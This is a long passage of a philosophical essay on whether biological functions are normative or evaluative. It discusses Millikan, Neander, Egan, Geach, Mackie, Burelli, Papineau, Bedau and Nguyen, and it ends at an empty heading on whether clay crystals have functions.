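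Neander reaches a different verdict on the toad because she looks at the mechanism that produces the signal. Selection favoured visual systems that responded to small, dark, moving things, since these were often food. It can't have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value, because toads' visual systems have never had one. On her view, the firing therefore represents something like "a small, dark, moving thing there". The cardboard fits that description, so the toad has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

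Error is still possible on this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a frog with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. The signal for small, dark, moving things is false if it occurs in response to something large and looming. Egan thinks Neander wins this argument with Millikan, because the cells don't fire in response to food that doesn't look like a moving worm.

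Millikan and Neander thus derive different standards from the same evolutionary history. They disagree about which past facts determine what the signal represents, and neither appeals to what would be good for the toad to settle this.

Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, illustrate the gap between accuracy and benefit. A mutation gives the kimu a state that red triggers and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. If someone plants a red flag among the predators, the kimu will walk towards it. On Neander's theory, they see the flag correctly and may die as a result, whereas on Millikan's, their state falsely represents something like "fewer predators this way".

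Millikan also allows that a true representation may not benefit the animal. Critics objected that on her theory the frog's signal should mean "food that is not infected", since infected flies did not help its ancestors. She replied that the signal can't mean this, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about infection. If she is right, a frog can correctly represent an infected fly as food and die from eating it.

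### Is a descriptive norm enough for error?

Departing from a descriptive norm is not always an error. A cold July departs from the average, and a stopped heart fails to do what ancestral hearts did, but neither is false. A theory that treats functional norms as descriptive therefore needs some way to distinguish the toad's error from the heart's failure.

For Millikan, representations differ from hearts in that they vary systematically with what they represent. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers of danger. As Ryder and colleagues explain, the other beavers' escape succeeds in the usual way only if there is oxygen as well as danger, but the slap does not represent oxygen. It represents danger because its time and place vary with those of the danger, and the other beavers use it accordingly. Millikan therefore accounts for falsehood by adding to functions a correspondence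 between signals and the world, and she doesn't need to add a value.

Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that Neander's version adds enough. She counts a state as intentional, or about something in the way thoughts are, if it loosely represents something and could be in error. They think this test lets in too much, including states described by rival theories that Neander rejects. They also raise the possibility that our experiences represent colours as simple properties quite different from the ways surfaces reflect light. A visual system could then do exactly what selection favoured and still be wrong all the time. Neander's theory rules this out, and they suspect that she would simply deny that it happens. If they are right, her theory doesn't fully explain what it is for a state to be about something, but it doesn't follow that a value or an obligation would supply what is missing.

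Other philosophers think meaning requires something stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* describes the view that a mental state has content only if certain norms are in force for it. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, separates this kind of claim from the trivial claim that meaningful expressions have conditions in which they apply correctly. Philosophers do not usually think the trivial claim threatens naturalism, and Millikan and Neander need only a similar claim about mental states.

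Jacob (2001), in *Is meaning intrinsically normative?*, appears to disagree with them. He accepts the selected-effects theory and hopes to explain meaning in natural terms, yet he says that a heart that doesn't pump fails to do what it "ought to do". This seems to be the inference from function to "ought" that Neander and Schulte say defenders of teleosemantics may all reject.

His opponent is Paul Horwich, who holds that facts about meaning are not themselves normative. On this view they resemble facts about storms, which are physical events that people may deplore for ruining their plans. The French word "chien" means dog, so people who want to communicate with French speakers ought to apply it only to dogs, but this "ought" comes from their desire to communicate.

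Jacob finds this plausible for words but not for thoughts. If someone hears barking and thinks of a dog, the thought comes automatically and needn't involve any desire. The concept still applies correctly only to dogs, even if the person would prefer to have false beliefs. He concludes that the difference between correct and incorrect thoughts doesn't depend on anyone's desires, and traces it to biological functions.

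The argument works against Horwich, but Millikan and Neander also hold that functional standards are independent of desires. Jacob's "ought" is also weak. He says that nobody can knowingly violate it. A French speaker can deliberately call a horse "mouton", the word for sheep, but nobody who hears a horse galloping can deliberately take it for a sheep. Jacob answers the objection that a norm nobody can knowingly violate isn't a norm by saying that some norms apply to mechanisms inside us that have no awareness or motives. *Norms of Intentionality: Norms that Don't Guide* takes a similar position, that content involves norms that do not motivate thinkers to follow them. An "ought" of this kind gives nobody a reason to do anything, so Jacob's disagreement with Neander seems to be largely about whether to use the word.

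### Egan's adding machine

Egan accepts that cognitive systems make mistakes by some standard, but denies that the standard comes from selection. She is arguing against Neander, who claims in *A Mark of the Mental* that physiologists rely on functions that permit malfunction, and that cognitive scientists rely on the same kind when they explain how brains process information. Neander holds that function and information together yield what she calls "normative aboutness", and concludes that cognitive science already supports her sort of theory.

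Egan replies that cognitive scientists who study computation use a mathematical standard. To explain how desert ants find their way home, for instance, they suggest that the ant's nervous system computes the direction and distance to the nest. They then explain how this computation gets the ant home in its normal surroundings. The explanation doesn't mention how the ant's ancestors evolved.

She illustrates the standard with a device that adds. An interpretation pairs some of its physical states with numbers. If it goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it then goes into the state for 99 instead, it has made a mistake. If damage puts it into a state that the interpretation pairs with no number, it has malfunctioned without giving a wrong answer. We can tell these outcomes apart using only addition and the interpretation, without considering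 the device's history.

Egan makes a similar point about the toad. Researchers have to discover what T5-2 cells respond to before anyone can say what selection favoured them for. By then, she thinks, they have already explained how the toad recognises prey. She regards talk of what the cells "represent" as a convenient gloss on this explanation.

If Egan is right, teleosemantics loses some of its scientific support, but the standard of correctness looks no more evaluative than before. Answering 99 to 57 + 43 is wrong because the sum is 100, whether or not the error matters to anyone.

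*Functional analysis and the species design* (Neander 2017) had already argued that functions help to explain how bodies and brains operate, even if a function fixed by past selection has no causal power of its own. According to Martinez, Neander's book argues from the fact that scientists often work out how normal vision operates by studying people with brain damage. To do so, they must treat some brains as impaired, and a brain can be impaired only if there is a way it normally functions. But Egan could accept all of this and say that the relevant kind of normal functioning is correct computation. Neander needs a further argument that the relevant kind must be the one that selection determines.

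One possible argument begins with the question of why addition is the right standard for Egan's device. Suppose the device always gives 99 for 57 and 43, and the correct sum for every other pair. Call the function with exactly these values near-addition. The device computes near-addition perfectly. We can work out the sum of 57 and 43 by arithmetic, but not which of the two functions the device is computing. Saul Kripke made a puzzle of this kind famous by asking what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus".

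Egan can answer that scientists choose a well-understood function that explains how a system succeeds at some task, and that addition is a better choice than near-addition. This answer is reasonable, but it may make the standard depend on what the scientists want to explain. Millikan raises the same problem for Cummins's systemic functions. A washing machine's circuit diagram shows how its designers meant it to work, but the machine alone doesn't determine which changes in it count as damage. Michael Kirchhoff goes further in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, arguing that we should not be realists even about the mathematical content of computational models, because the models are idealised. The title of Egan's contribution to the exchange, *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, states the opposite view.

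Selection could supply the missing fact if the adder were part of an animal. If ancestral adders gave 100 for the inputs 57 and 43, and spread because they added, then addition is the standard and an output of 99 is a mistake. Jacob suggested something like this two decades before Egan's paper. He too used an adding device as an example of a mechanism with norms, and traced the norms of cognition to biological functions.

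If no ancestor ever had to add 57 and 43, the ancestors' successes fit near-addition as well as addition. Neander's reply to a related puzzle suggests a way to tell the two apart. The puzzle is why we should say that our eyes respond to green rather than to "grue", an invented property that a thing has if it is green and someone observes it before 2040, or if it is blue. According to Martinez, Neander answers that a visual system without a calendar can't be responding to grue. Similarly, if nothing in the ancestral adders treated 57 and 43 differently from other pairs, they were not computing near-addition.

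Egan can also appeal to how a device works, but only to how it works now. If an animal is born with a permanent fault that makes its adder give 99 for this one pair, the adder does now work differently for that pair. A selected-effects theorist can still call the answer a mistake, because the ancestral adders had no such fault. Without that history, Egan has to explain why the animal has a faulty adder rather than a normally working near-adder.

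## Whether "a good heart" is a real evaluation

Most people would call a faulty adder a bad adder and a heart that pumps well a good heart, without telling anyone to do anything. This suggests a position between bare description and obligation. Perhaps functions make things good or bad of their kind, so that "this is a good heart" evaluates the heart even if it implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

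### "Good" in front of a noun

Much of the discussion goes back to Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956), which distinguishes two ways an adjective can combine with a noun. People can discover separately that a red car is red and that it is a car. Geach imagines seeing that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car by one of them seeing that it is good and the other that it is a car. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal.

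Geach argues that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. A thing is always good as a thing of some kind, and if we leave out the noun, the context has to supply it. He compares "good" to "the square of". We can't multiply every number by the same number to get its square, but "square" is not ambiguous, and each number has a definite square. Similarly, good knives and good stomachs have little in common, but once we know what a stomach is, what makes a good one does not depend on anyone's tastes.

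Geach's opponents, whom he calls the Oxford Moralists, thought that the main use of "good" is to commend things. On their view, "that is a good book" means something like "I recommend that book". Geach replies that someone who calls a man a good burglar is not recommending him, except perhaps to a commando leader who needs one for a special job. When we say that someone has a good stomach, we are not reporting the opinion of a panel that judges stomachs.

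The Oxford Moralists answered that someone who doesn't know that hygrometers measure moisture in the air can still understand "good hygrometer", so "good" must mean something apart from any description of the instrument. Geach denies that this person fully understands the phrase. He knows only how to find out what it means, just as he may know what "the square of the number of people in Sark" means without knowing how many people live on the island.

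If Geach is right, we can easily derive evaluations from functions. Selection determines what hearts are for, that determines which hearts are good, and "this is a good heart" is as factual as a statement about squares. But this kind of evaluation is weak. Geach says that calling something a good A influences a person's choice only if the person wants an A. He thinks it is no accident that people who want a knife normally choose one they think is good. Someone who has no use for a knife can agree that it is good and still have no interest in it.

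### Whose requirements a good heart satisfies

J. L. Mackie, best known for arguing that objective values would be too strange to exist, also gave an account of the everyday uses of "good". Ridge (2020) explains in *Reinventing Ethics* that, on this account, to call something good is to say that it is the kind of thing that would satisfy the requirements in question. Context determines which requirements those are, and they can come from people's desires and interests or from institutions such as chess. Mackie treats "ought" and "reason" similarly. Roughly, people have a reason to do whatever would help satisfy some requirement.

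Words like "knife" and "hygrometer" imply requirements, because nobody knows what a hygrometer is without knowing what it is for. Geach would agree with this, but Mackie takes requirements to be something like wants or interests. In his view, a functional word always involves somebody's interests, and hygrometers have a standard to meet because people want to know how damp the air is.

Mackie also distinguishes between speaking about an institution from the outside and speaking within it. An anthropologist can report that a gift is good by local standards. When the giver's aunt calls it a good gift, she also endorses those standards. If a real evaluation requires such endorsement, the same sentence about a heart may be a real evaluation in one use and not in another. A pathologist may say "a good heart" and mean only that the organ could pump well, whereas a patient who hears that she has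 a good heart will usually be glad.

On Mackie's account, calling a heart "good" brings in someone's interests. Natural selection has no wants or interests, so the obvious candidate is the heart's owner. Charles Pigden broadly follows Mackie in *Geach on 'Good'*, and says that a good X does, to a high or satisfactory degree, what Xs are supposed or required to do. Biologists discover what an organ is supposed to do by finding out what it must contribute to the smooth running of the whole body. We usually want our organs to be good because we depend on them, but this preference has limits. Pigden remarks that he does not give up alcohol merely because each drink kills another brain cell.

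What the body needs from an organ can differ from what selection favoured the organ for. Burelli imagines that we move to a planet with such strange gravity that pumping blood damages the body. On a historical theory, the function of our hearts would still be to pump. A heart that kept pumping strongly would be good by the standard of past selection but terrible by the standard of what the body needs. On Earth these two standards nearly always agree, so our talk of good hearts is no evidence that we have the historical one in mind.

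A further difficulty is that goodness comes in degrees. We can say that a heart malfunctions if we can tell hearts that can pump from hearts that can't, but to say which of two working hearts is better, we also need to know how much pumping is best. More is not always better, since a heart that beat all day as it does during a sprint would harm its owner. Selected-effects theorists can answer that the better heart is the one that pumps more like ancestral hearts did when they helped their owners survive and reproduce. This ranks hearts by how closely they resemble hearts that succeeded in the past, but the theorists would still need to show that the resemblance is a merit.

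### Burelli's case for functional goodness

Burelli thinks the historical standard is already evaluative. In his usage, a thing is functionally good when it performs its function well. A knife that can't cut is not a good knife, even if it is light, durable and beautiful. If history alone determines a thing's function, it also determines what counts as performing that function well, whatever anyone thinks.

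He argues that such standards are independent of morality. Cutting well is not a moral virtue in a knife, and it would probably be a fault in a microwave oven. Hitler's heart was a good one if it pumped his blood well, although people had reasons to want it to be a bad one.

In other cases, functional and moral standards conflict. A good assassin is good at killing people, and if morality forbids killing for money, a good assassin can't be a good man. Burelli thinks that the moral standard clearly takes precedence here, and that there should be no assassins. Soldiers are a harder case. The German army in the Second World War had many good soldiers, however repugnant its cause. A man who scrupulously follows the laws of war but can't fight is hardly a good soldier. If morality forbade us to harm people, no good person could be a good soldier, yet many would say that a state needs soldiers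 to survive. Burelli concludes that a functional standard can sometimes take precedence over a moral one.

Burelli considers the objection that these judgements are entirely moral, since we accept the standard for soldiers and reject the one for assassins on moral grounds. He replies that someone who fights in an unjust war can still be a good soldier. That shows that the standard doesn't depend on morality, but the objection was about why the standard matters. Burelli explains this by appealing to our survival, which depends on soldiers and hearts but not on assassins. So a heart's function determines what a good heart does, and we have a reason to want one because we wish to stay alive.

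Burelli also responds to the worry that there are far too many functions for each to have its own kind of normativity. He says there is only one kind, functional normativity, with many instances, just as prudence is one kind of normativity although what is prudent differs from person to person. The comparison is not very close. Prudence always concerns a person's own good, so we can see why people should care about it. On Burelli's account, functions are effects that help explain why things exist. Knives, hearts and the coats of parasites have this in common, but it is not obviously something to care about.

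A standard can also easily be independent of morality or conflict with it. The rules for Jacob's treehouse, which McPherson and Plunkett describe, are independent of morality. If Jacob added a rule that visitors must insult his sister, his rules would conflict with morality, but that would not make them any more important.

### An argument that the standard is a norm in form only

Philippa Foot discussed a similar case in her 1972 essay *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*. According to the etiquette of her day, people should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule still applies to people who find it silly or gain nothing by following it, so this "should" does not depend on anyone's desires. Yet the rule alone doesn't seem to give these people any reason to follow it. Philosophers now often call standards like this "formally" normative, which leaves open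 whether they have any authority.

One can argue that the functions of hearts are like etiquette in this respect:

1. A genuine norm gives someone a reason.
2. The fact that selection favoured a trait for an effect gives nobody a reason to want that effect.
3. So the standard set by past selection is a norm in form only.

The second premise has support within teleosemantics. In *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a published exchange with Tanney, David Papineau defends a teleosemantic theory of belief but denies that biological design implies any "ought". He suggests that natural selection may have designed our knuckles for hitting people, and that it has designed some male traits to encourage sexual predation. It doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people or be predatory. He calls inferring an "ought" from biological design a vulgar and dangerous error.

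People have reasons to want their hearts to pump, but those reasons don't depend on the history of hearts. Millikan's imaginary double came together by chance, so its heart has no history of selection, though it is otherwise the same as ours. If the double's heart began to fail, a cardiologist would have just as much reason to treat it. On Burelli's planet, hearts have the same history as ours, but their pumping no longer benefits us. We would want our hearts to pump less there, and the fact that pumping was their function would be no reason to put up with the damage.

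Selection history can still be useful evidence. A surgeon might learn that an unfamiliar structure in a patient was selected for filtering blood. She would then have a reason not to remove it, because the patient probably still needs it. But if tests showed that it was poisoning him, she would not have to weigh the poisoning against the structure's selection history. So the second premise is true if it means that selection by itself gives nobody a reason.

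The first premise is harder to assess, because "gives someone a reason" can be read weakly. A burglar's skill gives the commando leader a reason to choose him, and a visitor who wants to please Jacob has a reason to speak in rhyme. If a norm is genuine whenever somebody with a suitable aim has a reason to comply, then almost any standard is a genuine norm, including the standard for hearts, since patients want to live. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that a genuine norm itself gives people a reason, whatever their aims. But an authoritative norm is by definition one that does this, so the argument shows only that functional norms are not authoritative. "A good heart" could still be an evaluation in some weaker sense.

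Geach would count "a good heart" as a real evaluation, because he thinks a good burglar really is good of his kind even if nobody has a reason to want burglars. Philosophers who analyse the good as whatever it is fitting to approve of may disagree. If the burglar's skill doesn't merit approval, they can say that calling him good merely ranks him among burglars. The dispute may be partly about the word "evaluation". But if Geach's sense is the relevant one, an evaluation need not suggest that the thing evaluated is desirable in any way.

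Making reasons relative to requirements too, as Mackie does, isn't enough to avoid the argument. If past selection set requirements, there would be reasons relative to them, but there would also be reasons relative to a thieves' code or a tyrant's wishes. Ridge argues that Mackie needed some way to treat our reasons for reforming morality as less arbitrary than these, and looks for one in Mackie's assumptions about rationality. So even someone who makes all reasons relative has to explain why some deserve more attention than others, and the fact that hearts have a history of selection doesn't explain this.

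### Where the norms of judgement come from

If functional norms have no authority, teleosemantics may seem unable to explain why we ought to believe what is true, but Papineau thinks it doesn't have to. He accepts that there are truths about how we ought to judge, but derives all of them from moral or personal values. In his view, truth is a descriptive property of beliefs, much as speed is of cars. People may want true beliefs, just as they may want fast cars, and truth may sometimes be morally valuable too. When truth is valuable in either way, we ought to judge in ways that lead to it.

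Papineau accepts that people sometimes have no such reason to seek the truth. An elderly man knows that he would be upset to learn how likely he is to develop cancer, so he avoids any evidence that might disturb his optimism. A youth hears that people who think too highly of themselves are happier and more successful, so he deliberately looks for flattering evidence about himself. Neither is doing what he would need to in order to have true beliefs, but they don't want true beliefs on these subjects, and it isn't obvious to Papineau that they are acting improperly in any other sense.

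Turp (2011), in *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, argues that accounts of this type, including Papineau's, confuse epistemic reasons with practical ones. Epistemic reasons bear on whether a belief is true, and practical reasons on whether it would be useful to have it. The elderly man may have an excellent practical reason to stay optimistic, but his doctor could still say that the evidence doesn't support his optimism, and whether she was right wouldn't depend on what he wants to believe. Papineau might reply that whether evidence supports a belief is a descriptive matter. But even if Papineau is wrong, and the man has a reason to respect the evidence whatever he wants, selection doesn't explain that reason. The fact that believing the truth helped his ancestors have children would hardly give him one.

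Papineau's main opponents are philosophers who explain truth in terms of prior norms of judgement and think that naturalism can't accommodate those norms. He thinks Millikan's theory of content includes no such norms and that she is wrong to believe it does. They may disagree mainly about the word "norm", since Papineau assumes that a norm must prescribe something and Millikan doesn't.

Some philosophers have thought that minds must have a history because mental states are subject to norms. Fred Dretske (2001) describes their reasoning in *Norms, History and the Mental*. These philosophers, he writes, "discern, or think they discern," a normative quality in mental affairs. Mental states seem to have a way they are supposed to be, and these philosophers think only a process such as natural selection or learning could create a difference between how something is and how it is supposed to be.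 They conclude that an object that came together by accident would have no purpose, and could not think or perceive. Dretske accepts that minds need a history, but he doesn't find these arguments entirely convincing.

He illustrates their conclusion with fossils, which also need the right past. A stone that formed by chance in the shape of an ammonite would not be a fossil, because no ammonite helped to form it. But nobody thinks fossils are therefore subject to norms. A history can be essential to what something is without setting any standard for it, so the claim that minds need a history does not depend on the claim that they involve norms. Even where history does set a standard, as it does for hearts, that standard may have no authority.

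### A thumbscrew and a virus

Torturers once used thumbscrews to crush their victims' thumbs. A thumbscrew that is quick to fit, impossible to slip out of and extremely painful is clearly a good thumbscrew, but philosophers are committed to different accounts of what is good about it.

Geach can say that "a good thumbscrew" describes the device and commends nothing. He cannot add that it is a bad thing, because he thinks "thing" is too empty a word to supply a standard. He has to say instead that torturing someone with it is a bad human act. Pigden thinks this sort of restriction conflicts with how people talk. His example is a nuclear missile that is excellent as a missile and also, in his opinion, evil. People who call it evil don't mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon. He also cites *1066 and All That*, a parody of school history books. In the parody, a Good King can be a Bad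 Man, and many kinds of events are Good Things. If Pigden is right, we can say that the thumbscrew is a good thumbscrew and also call it bad without having any noun in mind, and its function settles only whether it is a good thumbscrew.

On Mackie's account, the thumbscrew satisfies the requirements of people who want to cause pain. A museum guide can point this out without endorsing those requirements. Burelli can say of the thumbscrew, as he does of the assassin, that it meets a real functional standard but morality takes priority. Someone who thinks the standard is a norm in form only will reply that morality has nothing to take priority over, because the thumbscrew's function never counted in favour of using it.

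We can compare this with a case where one real reason outweighs another. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to take a child to hospital does the right thing, but he still owes the friend an explanation because the promise still mattered. A museum that permanently locks up an excellent thumbscrew has nothing to explain or regret. This suggests that the thumbscrew's excellence never carried any weight as a reason.

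Papineau reports an argument by the philosopher John Broome that even a torturer who wants a confession, and would get one with the good thumbscrew, need not be someone who ought to use it. It may be true that he ought, if he wants a confession, to use the good thumbscrew. It doesn't follow from this and the fact that he wants one that he ought to use it. The same kind of inference fails for necessity. Necessarily, if John is married, he has a wife. John is married, but it isn't necessary that he has a wife, because he might have stayed single.

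A thumbscrew has makers and users whose purposes explain its standard, but a virus has neither. Viruses that infect people typically have surface proteins that attach to human cells and help the virus get inside. If the virus spread because earlier copies of these proteins attached to cells, then attaching is their function, and a mutant protein that can't attach malfunctions. Burelli then has to call the working protein good and the mutant one bad. He can do so consistently, and add that we have every reason to hope for bad proteins, just as people had every reason to hope that Hitler's heart was bad.

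Followers of Mackie have more trouble, because they must find someone whose interests "good" refers to. A researcher who uses viruses to carry genes into cells needs one that infects efficiently, while a vaccine maker may prefer one that infects poorly, so they can call different viruses good. If we leave such people out, a follower of Mackie has to attribute interests to the virus or say that "good at infecting" merely describes what it does. The second option is quite natural, since we also say that acid is good at dissolving metal and that rain is good at finding holes in a roof, though neither has a function.

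Selection makes it possible for parts of the virus to malfunction. A surface protein that can't attach to cells is malfunctioning, while acid too diluted to dissolve metal is not. But it is hard to say how the protein's malfunction is bad. It isn't bad for the people the virus would have infected, who have no reason to regret it. It might be bad for the virus, but only if a virus can be better or worse off.

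## The argument that functions must involve something good

A selected-effects theorist can say that the virus's protein has a function and leave open whether a virus can be better or worse off. Some critics disagree, because they think nothing is for producing an effect unless the effect is good for something. They conclude that a definition that mentions only past causes leaves out part of what a function is. If they are right, functional norms are inherently evaluative, and the argument about the zebra foal shows only what earlier stripes did, not what her stripes are for.

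### The man who could not let go

Wright came to accept a version of this criticism of his own analysis. Suppose a man unknowingly takes hold of a live metal pole. The current tightens his grip so that he can't let go, and letting go would break the circuit. So the current is flowing through him because it clamps his hand to the pole, and it clamps his hand because it is flowing. This satisfies both conditions of Wright's 1973 analysis, which therefore implies, obviously wrongly, that clamping the man's hand is the function of the current.

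Wright tells this story about himself in his epilogue to Huneman's *Functions* (2013), a collection of essays. He still thinks the current flows because of what it does to his hand, but it doesn't flow in order to do that. He now says that an effect is what something is for only if it is also a "virtue", meaning that it is good for something. Many stovetops have a backsplash, a raised panel at the back, in order to make cleaning up after cooking easier. Easy cleaning is good for people who cook, and Wright adds that this goodness is one of the causes of stovetops having backsplashes.

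He needs that addition. Suppose the man is hanging from the pole above a long drop, so the current saves his life by clamping his hand. The current now flows because of an effect that is very good for him, but it still doesn't flow in order to save him, since it would clamp his hand whether or not he benefited.

For living things, Wright says, the virtue of a trait would naturally be the advantage it gives in the struggle for survival. He attributes this advantage mainly to the species, because some ways of mating and rearing young are bad for the animals that engage in them. But if "advantage" means only that the trait led to more offspring, everything selection favours is a virtue by definition, and selected-effects theorists can accept the amendment without accepting any values. If it means a real benefit, something has to receive it, and a species is not an obvious candidate.

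Wright traces the goodness in purposes back to agents, whose interests we can discover by watching them. We might find, for instance, that a rabbit likes blue things and is digging in a pile of grey rocks to reach a blue one. This helps explain the goodness in the purposes of rabbits and of people who buy stovetops. But a plant's leaves have functions too, and it is much less clear that a plant is an agent.

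The man at the pole is not a counterexample to Millikan's definition, because the current is not a copy of earlier currents that clamped earlier hands. A counterexample would have to include copying and selection but nothing good.

### Crystals on a lifeless planet

The philosopher Mark Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, took such a case from the tiny crystals in clay and mud, which grow layer by layer. As Futility Closet's *Evolution Without Life* (2022) summarises the case, each layer copies the arrangement of atoms in the layer below, and can copy its defects too. A crystal that grows large enough splits, and the pieces become seeds for new crystals, which tend to have the same defects. New defects arise at random, and some of them affect a crystal's shape, how fast it grows or when it splits. Crystals with different defects therefore multiply at different rates,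 and all this could happen on a planet where nothing has ever lived.

Suppose one defect makes crystals split more readily, and so multiply slightly faster than crystals without it. The defect then spreads as stripes did in the invented herd. It also meets Millikan's three conditions. Earlier crystals with the defect split more readily because of it, other crystals lacked it, and the difference this made helps explain why so many crystals have it now. By these conditions, then, the defect's proper function is to make crystals split, and it malfunctions if an impurity in a crystal stops it from doing so.

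Bedau's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the selected-effects theory is true, a copied feature has the function of producing whatever effect selection favoured it for.
2. On a lifeless planet, selection can favour defects in crystals for their effects.
3. On a lifeless planet, nothing is for anything.
4. So the selected-effects theory is false.
5. What hearts do is good for something, and what the defects do is not.
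6. So goodness is what the theory leaves out.

The fourth step follows from the first three. The sixth step needs more support than the fifth provides, because hearts differ from defects in crystals in many other ways, such as being parts of far more complicated things. Bedau has to show that goodness is the difference that matters.

### Pendulums and marbles in bowls

Bedau's main attempt to do so is *Goal-directed systems and the good*, which appeared a year later and concerns goals rather than functions. It argues against the idea, dating from the early days of cybernetics, that a system has a goal if it tends to return to a certain state. The blood of mammals, for example, stays at about 90% water. When the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. On this theory, saying that the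 system has 90% as its goal means that it returns to 90% from different starting points and after different disturbances.

Marbles and pendulums behave in much the same way, though nobody thinks they have goals. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever we release it and however we knock it, and a pendulum comes back to rest.

Ernest Nagel and other defenders of the theory tried to exclude these systems as too simple. Bedau replies by making them more complicated. If the theory requires a system with a goal to depend on at least two independent variables, a pendulum can hang from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it requires two independent forces to restore the system to its state, the pendulum can have a steel bob with a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to coordinate would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which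 respond to the blood and not to each other. If the theory requires the causes to be complicated and indirect, one pendulum can hang from another, and the length of the rubber band can depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, but the system still has no goal.

Bedau then changes the marble's surroundings without changing how it moves. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble belongs to a system with a goal, and someone or something benefits from what it does. Bedau concludes that the original marble has no goal because its behaviour has no value to anything. Putting it in a larger system would not be enough to give it a goal, since a solar system with many moons and rings can contain parts that return to a steady state without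 having any goals.

But these examples don't isolate the role of value. A creature with an organ of balance presumably evolved, so its marble has a history of selection as well as a beneficiary. The people with the measuring instrument chose it for a purpose. A selected-effects theorist can say that the marbles get their functions from these histories. To separate the two explanations, we could imagine a pebble lodging by chance in a hollow in an animal's skull and improving its balance. The pebble benefits the animal, but it seems to do so by accident, just as noses hold up glasses by accident.

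This doesn't refute Bedau, who claims only that value is part of what the original marble lacks. But a theory that already requires selection doesn't imply that pendulums have goals or functions, so Bedau has to rely on the crystals to argue against it.

### What Bedau means by "good"

When Bedau says that water is good for a plant, he means that the plant has interests of its own, which don't depend on anyone else's valuing the plant, and that water promotes them. In the terms used here, the plant has a good of its own. This goodness isn't moral, and the plant needn't want the water or be aware of it. The vortex in a draining bathtub also needs water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests and so no good of its own.

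Bedau says that explaining this difference would take a theory of value, which he doesn't offer. He relies instead on most people's apparent agreement about plants, sticks and solar systems. His argument therefore depends on the judgements that the crystals have no functions and that nothing is good for them. Someone unsure what makes anything good for a plant will have trouble checking the second judgement.

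Many philosophers would also object that values can't be part of nature. Bedau quotes Callicott, who held that if all consciousness disappeared, good and evil would disappear with it. Bedau replies that he has only linked purposes to value, whatever value turns out to be. If values are projections of our feelings, then purposes are too. This would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain the mind by functions, because feelings would then be part of the explanation. Bedau's other replies avoid this problem. He points out that philosophers no longer agree on how to distinguish facts from values, and he thinks it fairly uncontroversial that we can find out by investigation whether a plant is healthy or flourishing.

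### Eve, Steve and value-free naturalism

In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen uses Bedau's ideas to argue against value-free naturalism. He divides this view into two claims, that science could in principle describe everything real and that scientific facts are never evaluative. He keeps the first but rejects the second, because biologists state facts about functions and, he argues, functions are evaluative. Bedau had already suggested in 1991 that naturalists could take a broader, roughly Aristotelian view, in which values are natural properties that science can investigate.

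Nguyen's main reason for thinking that functions are evaluative is the principle that a part of a living thing has a function only if performing it is in itself good for the organism. Pumping blood is good for a person, but the sound of the heartbeat is neither good nor bad. Nguyen says that pumping need only be good in one respect, not best overall, so the principle is compatible with the case of a man under torture who would be better off dead but whose heart still has the function of pumping. Some animals breed once and then die of the very high levels of stress hormones that sustain their mating. Nguyen says that producing these hormones is also good for them in one respect, because it helps them reproduce.

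The heartbeat example doesn't support Nguyen's principle over the selected-effects theory, which also denies that the heart's sound is a function. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't follow that functions are evaluative. A fracture may always be bad in some respect for the person who has it, but a fracture is just a break in a bone. Similarly, the effects that selection favours in organisms might always be good for them in some respect, but a function is just a selected effect. Nguyen needs the stronger claim, which he regards as common sense, that a heart has its function partly because pumping is good for its owner.

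Nguyen also argues that functions can exist without selection. Steen Rasmussen and other scientists are trying to build a protocell, a minimal living thing made from non-living molecules. It needs a container, a metabolism, and a program that stores information for controlling growth and reproduction. By 2016, Rasmussen's team still had no effective way for the DNA to copy itself. Nguyen calls the first complete protocell "Eve". One part of Eve takes in resources and uses them to keep Eve alive, so metabolism seems to be that part's function. But Eve has no parents, and natural selection did not produce it.

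One could reply that Eve's metabolising part gets its function from the scientists, who built it to metabolise. Nguyen therefore imagines Alice, an expert who has made hundreds of protocells. After a blow to the head, she confuses the part that metabolises with the part that stores information, though she still knows how to put the molecules together. She then makes Steve, an exact duplicate of Eve. Nobody intends Steve's metabolising part to metabolise, yet Nguyen thinks that this is plainly its function. Since Steve is a duplicate, he concludes that the same part of Eve has this function whatever its makers intended.

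Alice's experience is a problem for this argument. She presumably arranges the molecules as she does because protocells made that way have lived, and they lived because this part metabolised. So the part in Steve is a copy of earlier parts that metabolised, and it exists partly because they did. Millikan's definition requires this kind of history and includes no condition about what the copier believes. To remove the history, we would have to suppose that Steve came together by chance. But then Steve would be like Millikan's accidental double, whose heart has no function on her definition. Nguyen assumes that exact duplicates have parts with the same functions, which Millikan denies.

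### Do the crystals have functions after all?

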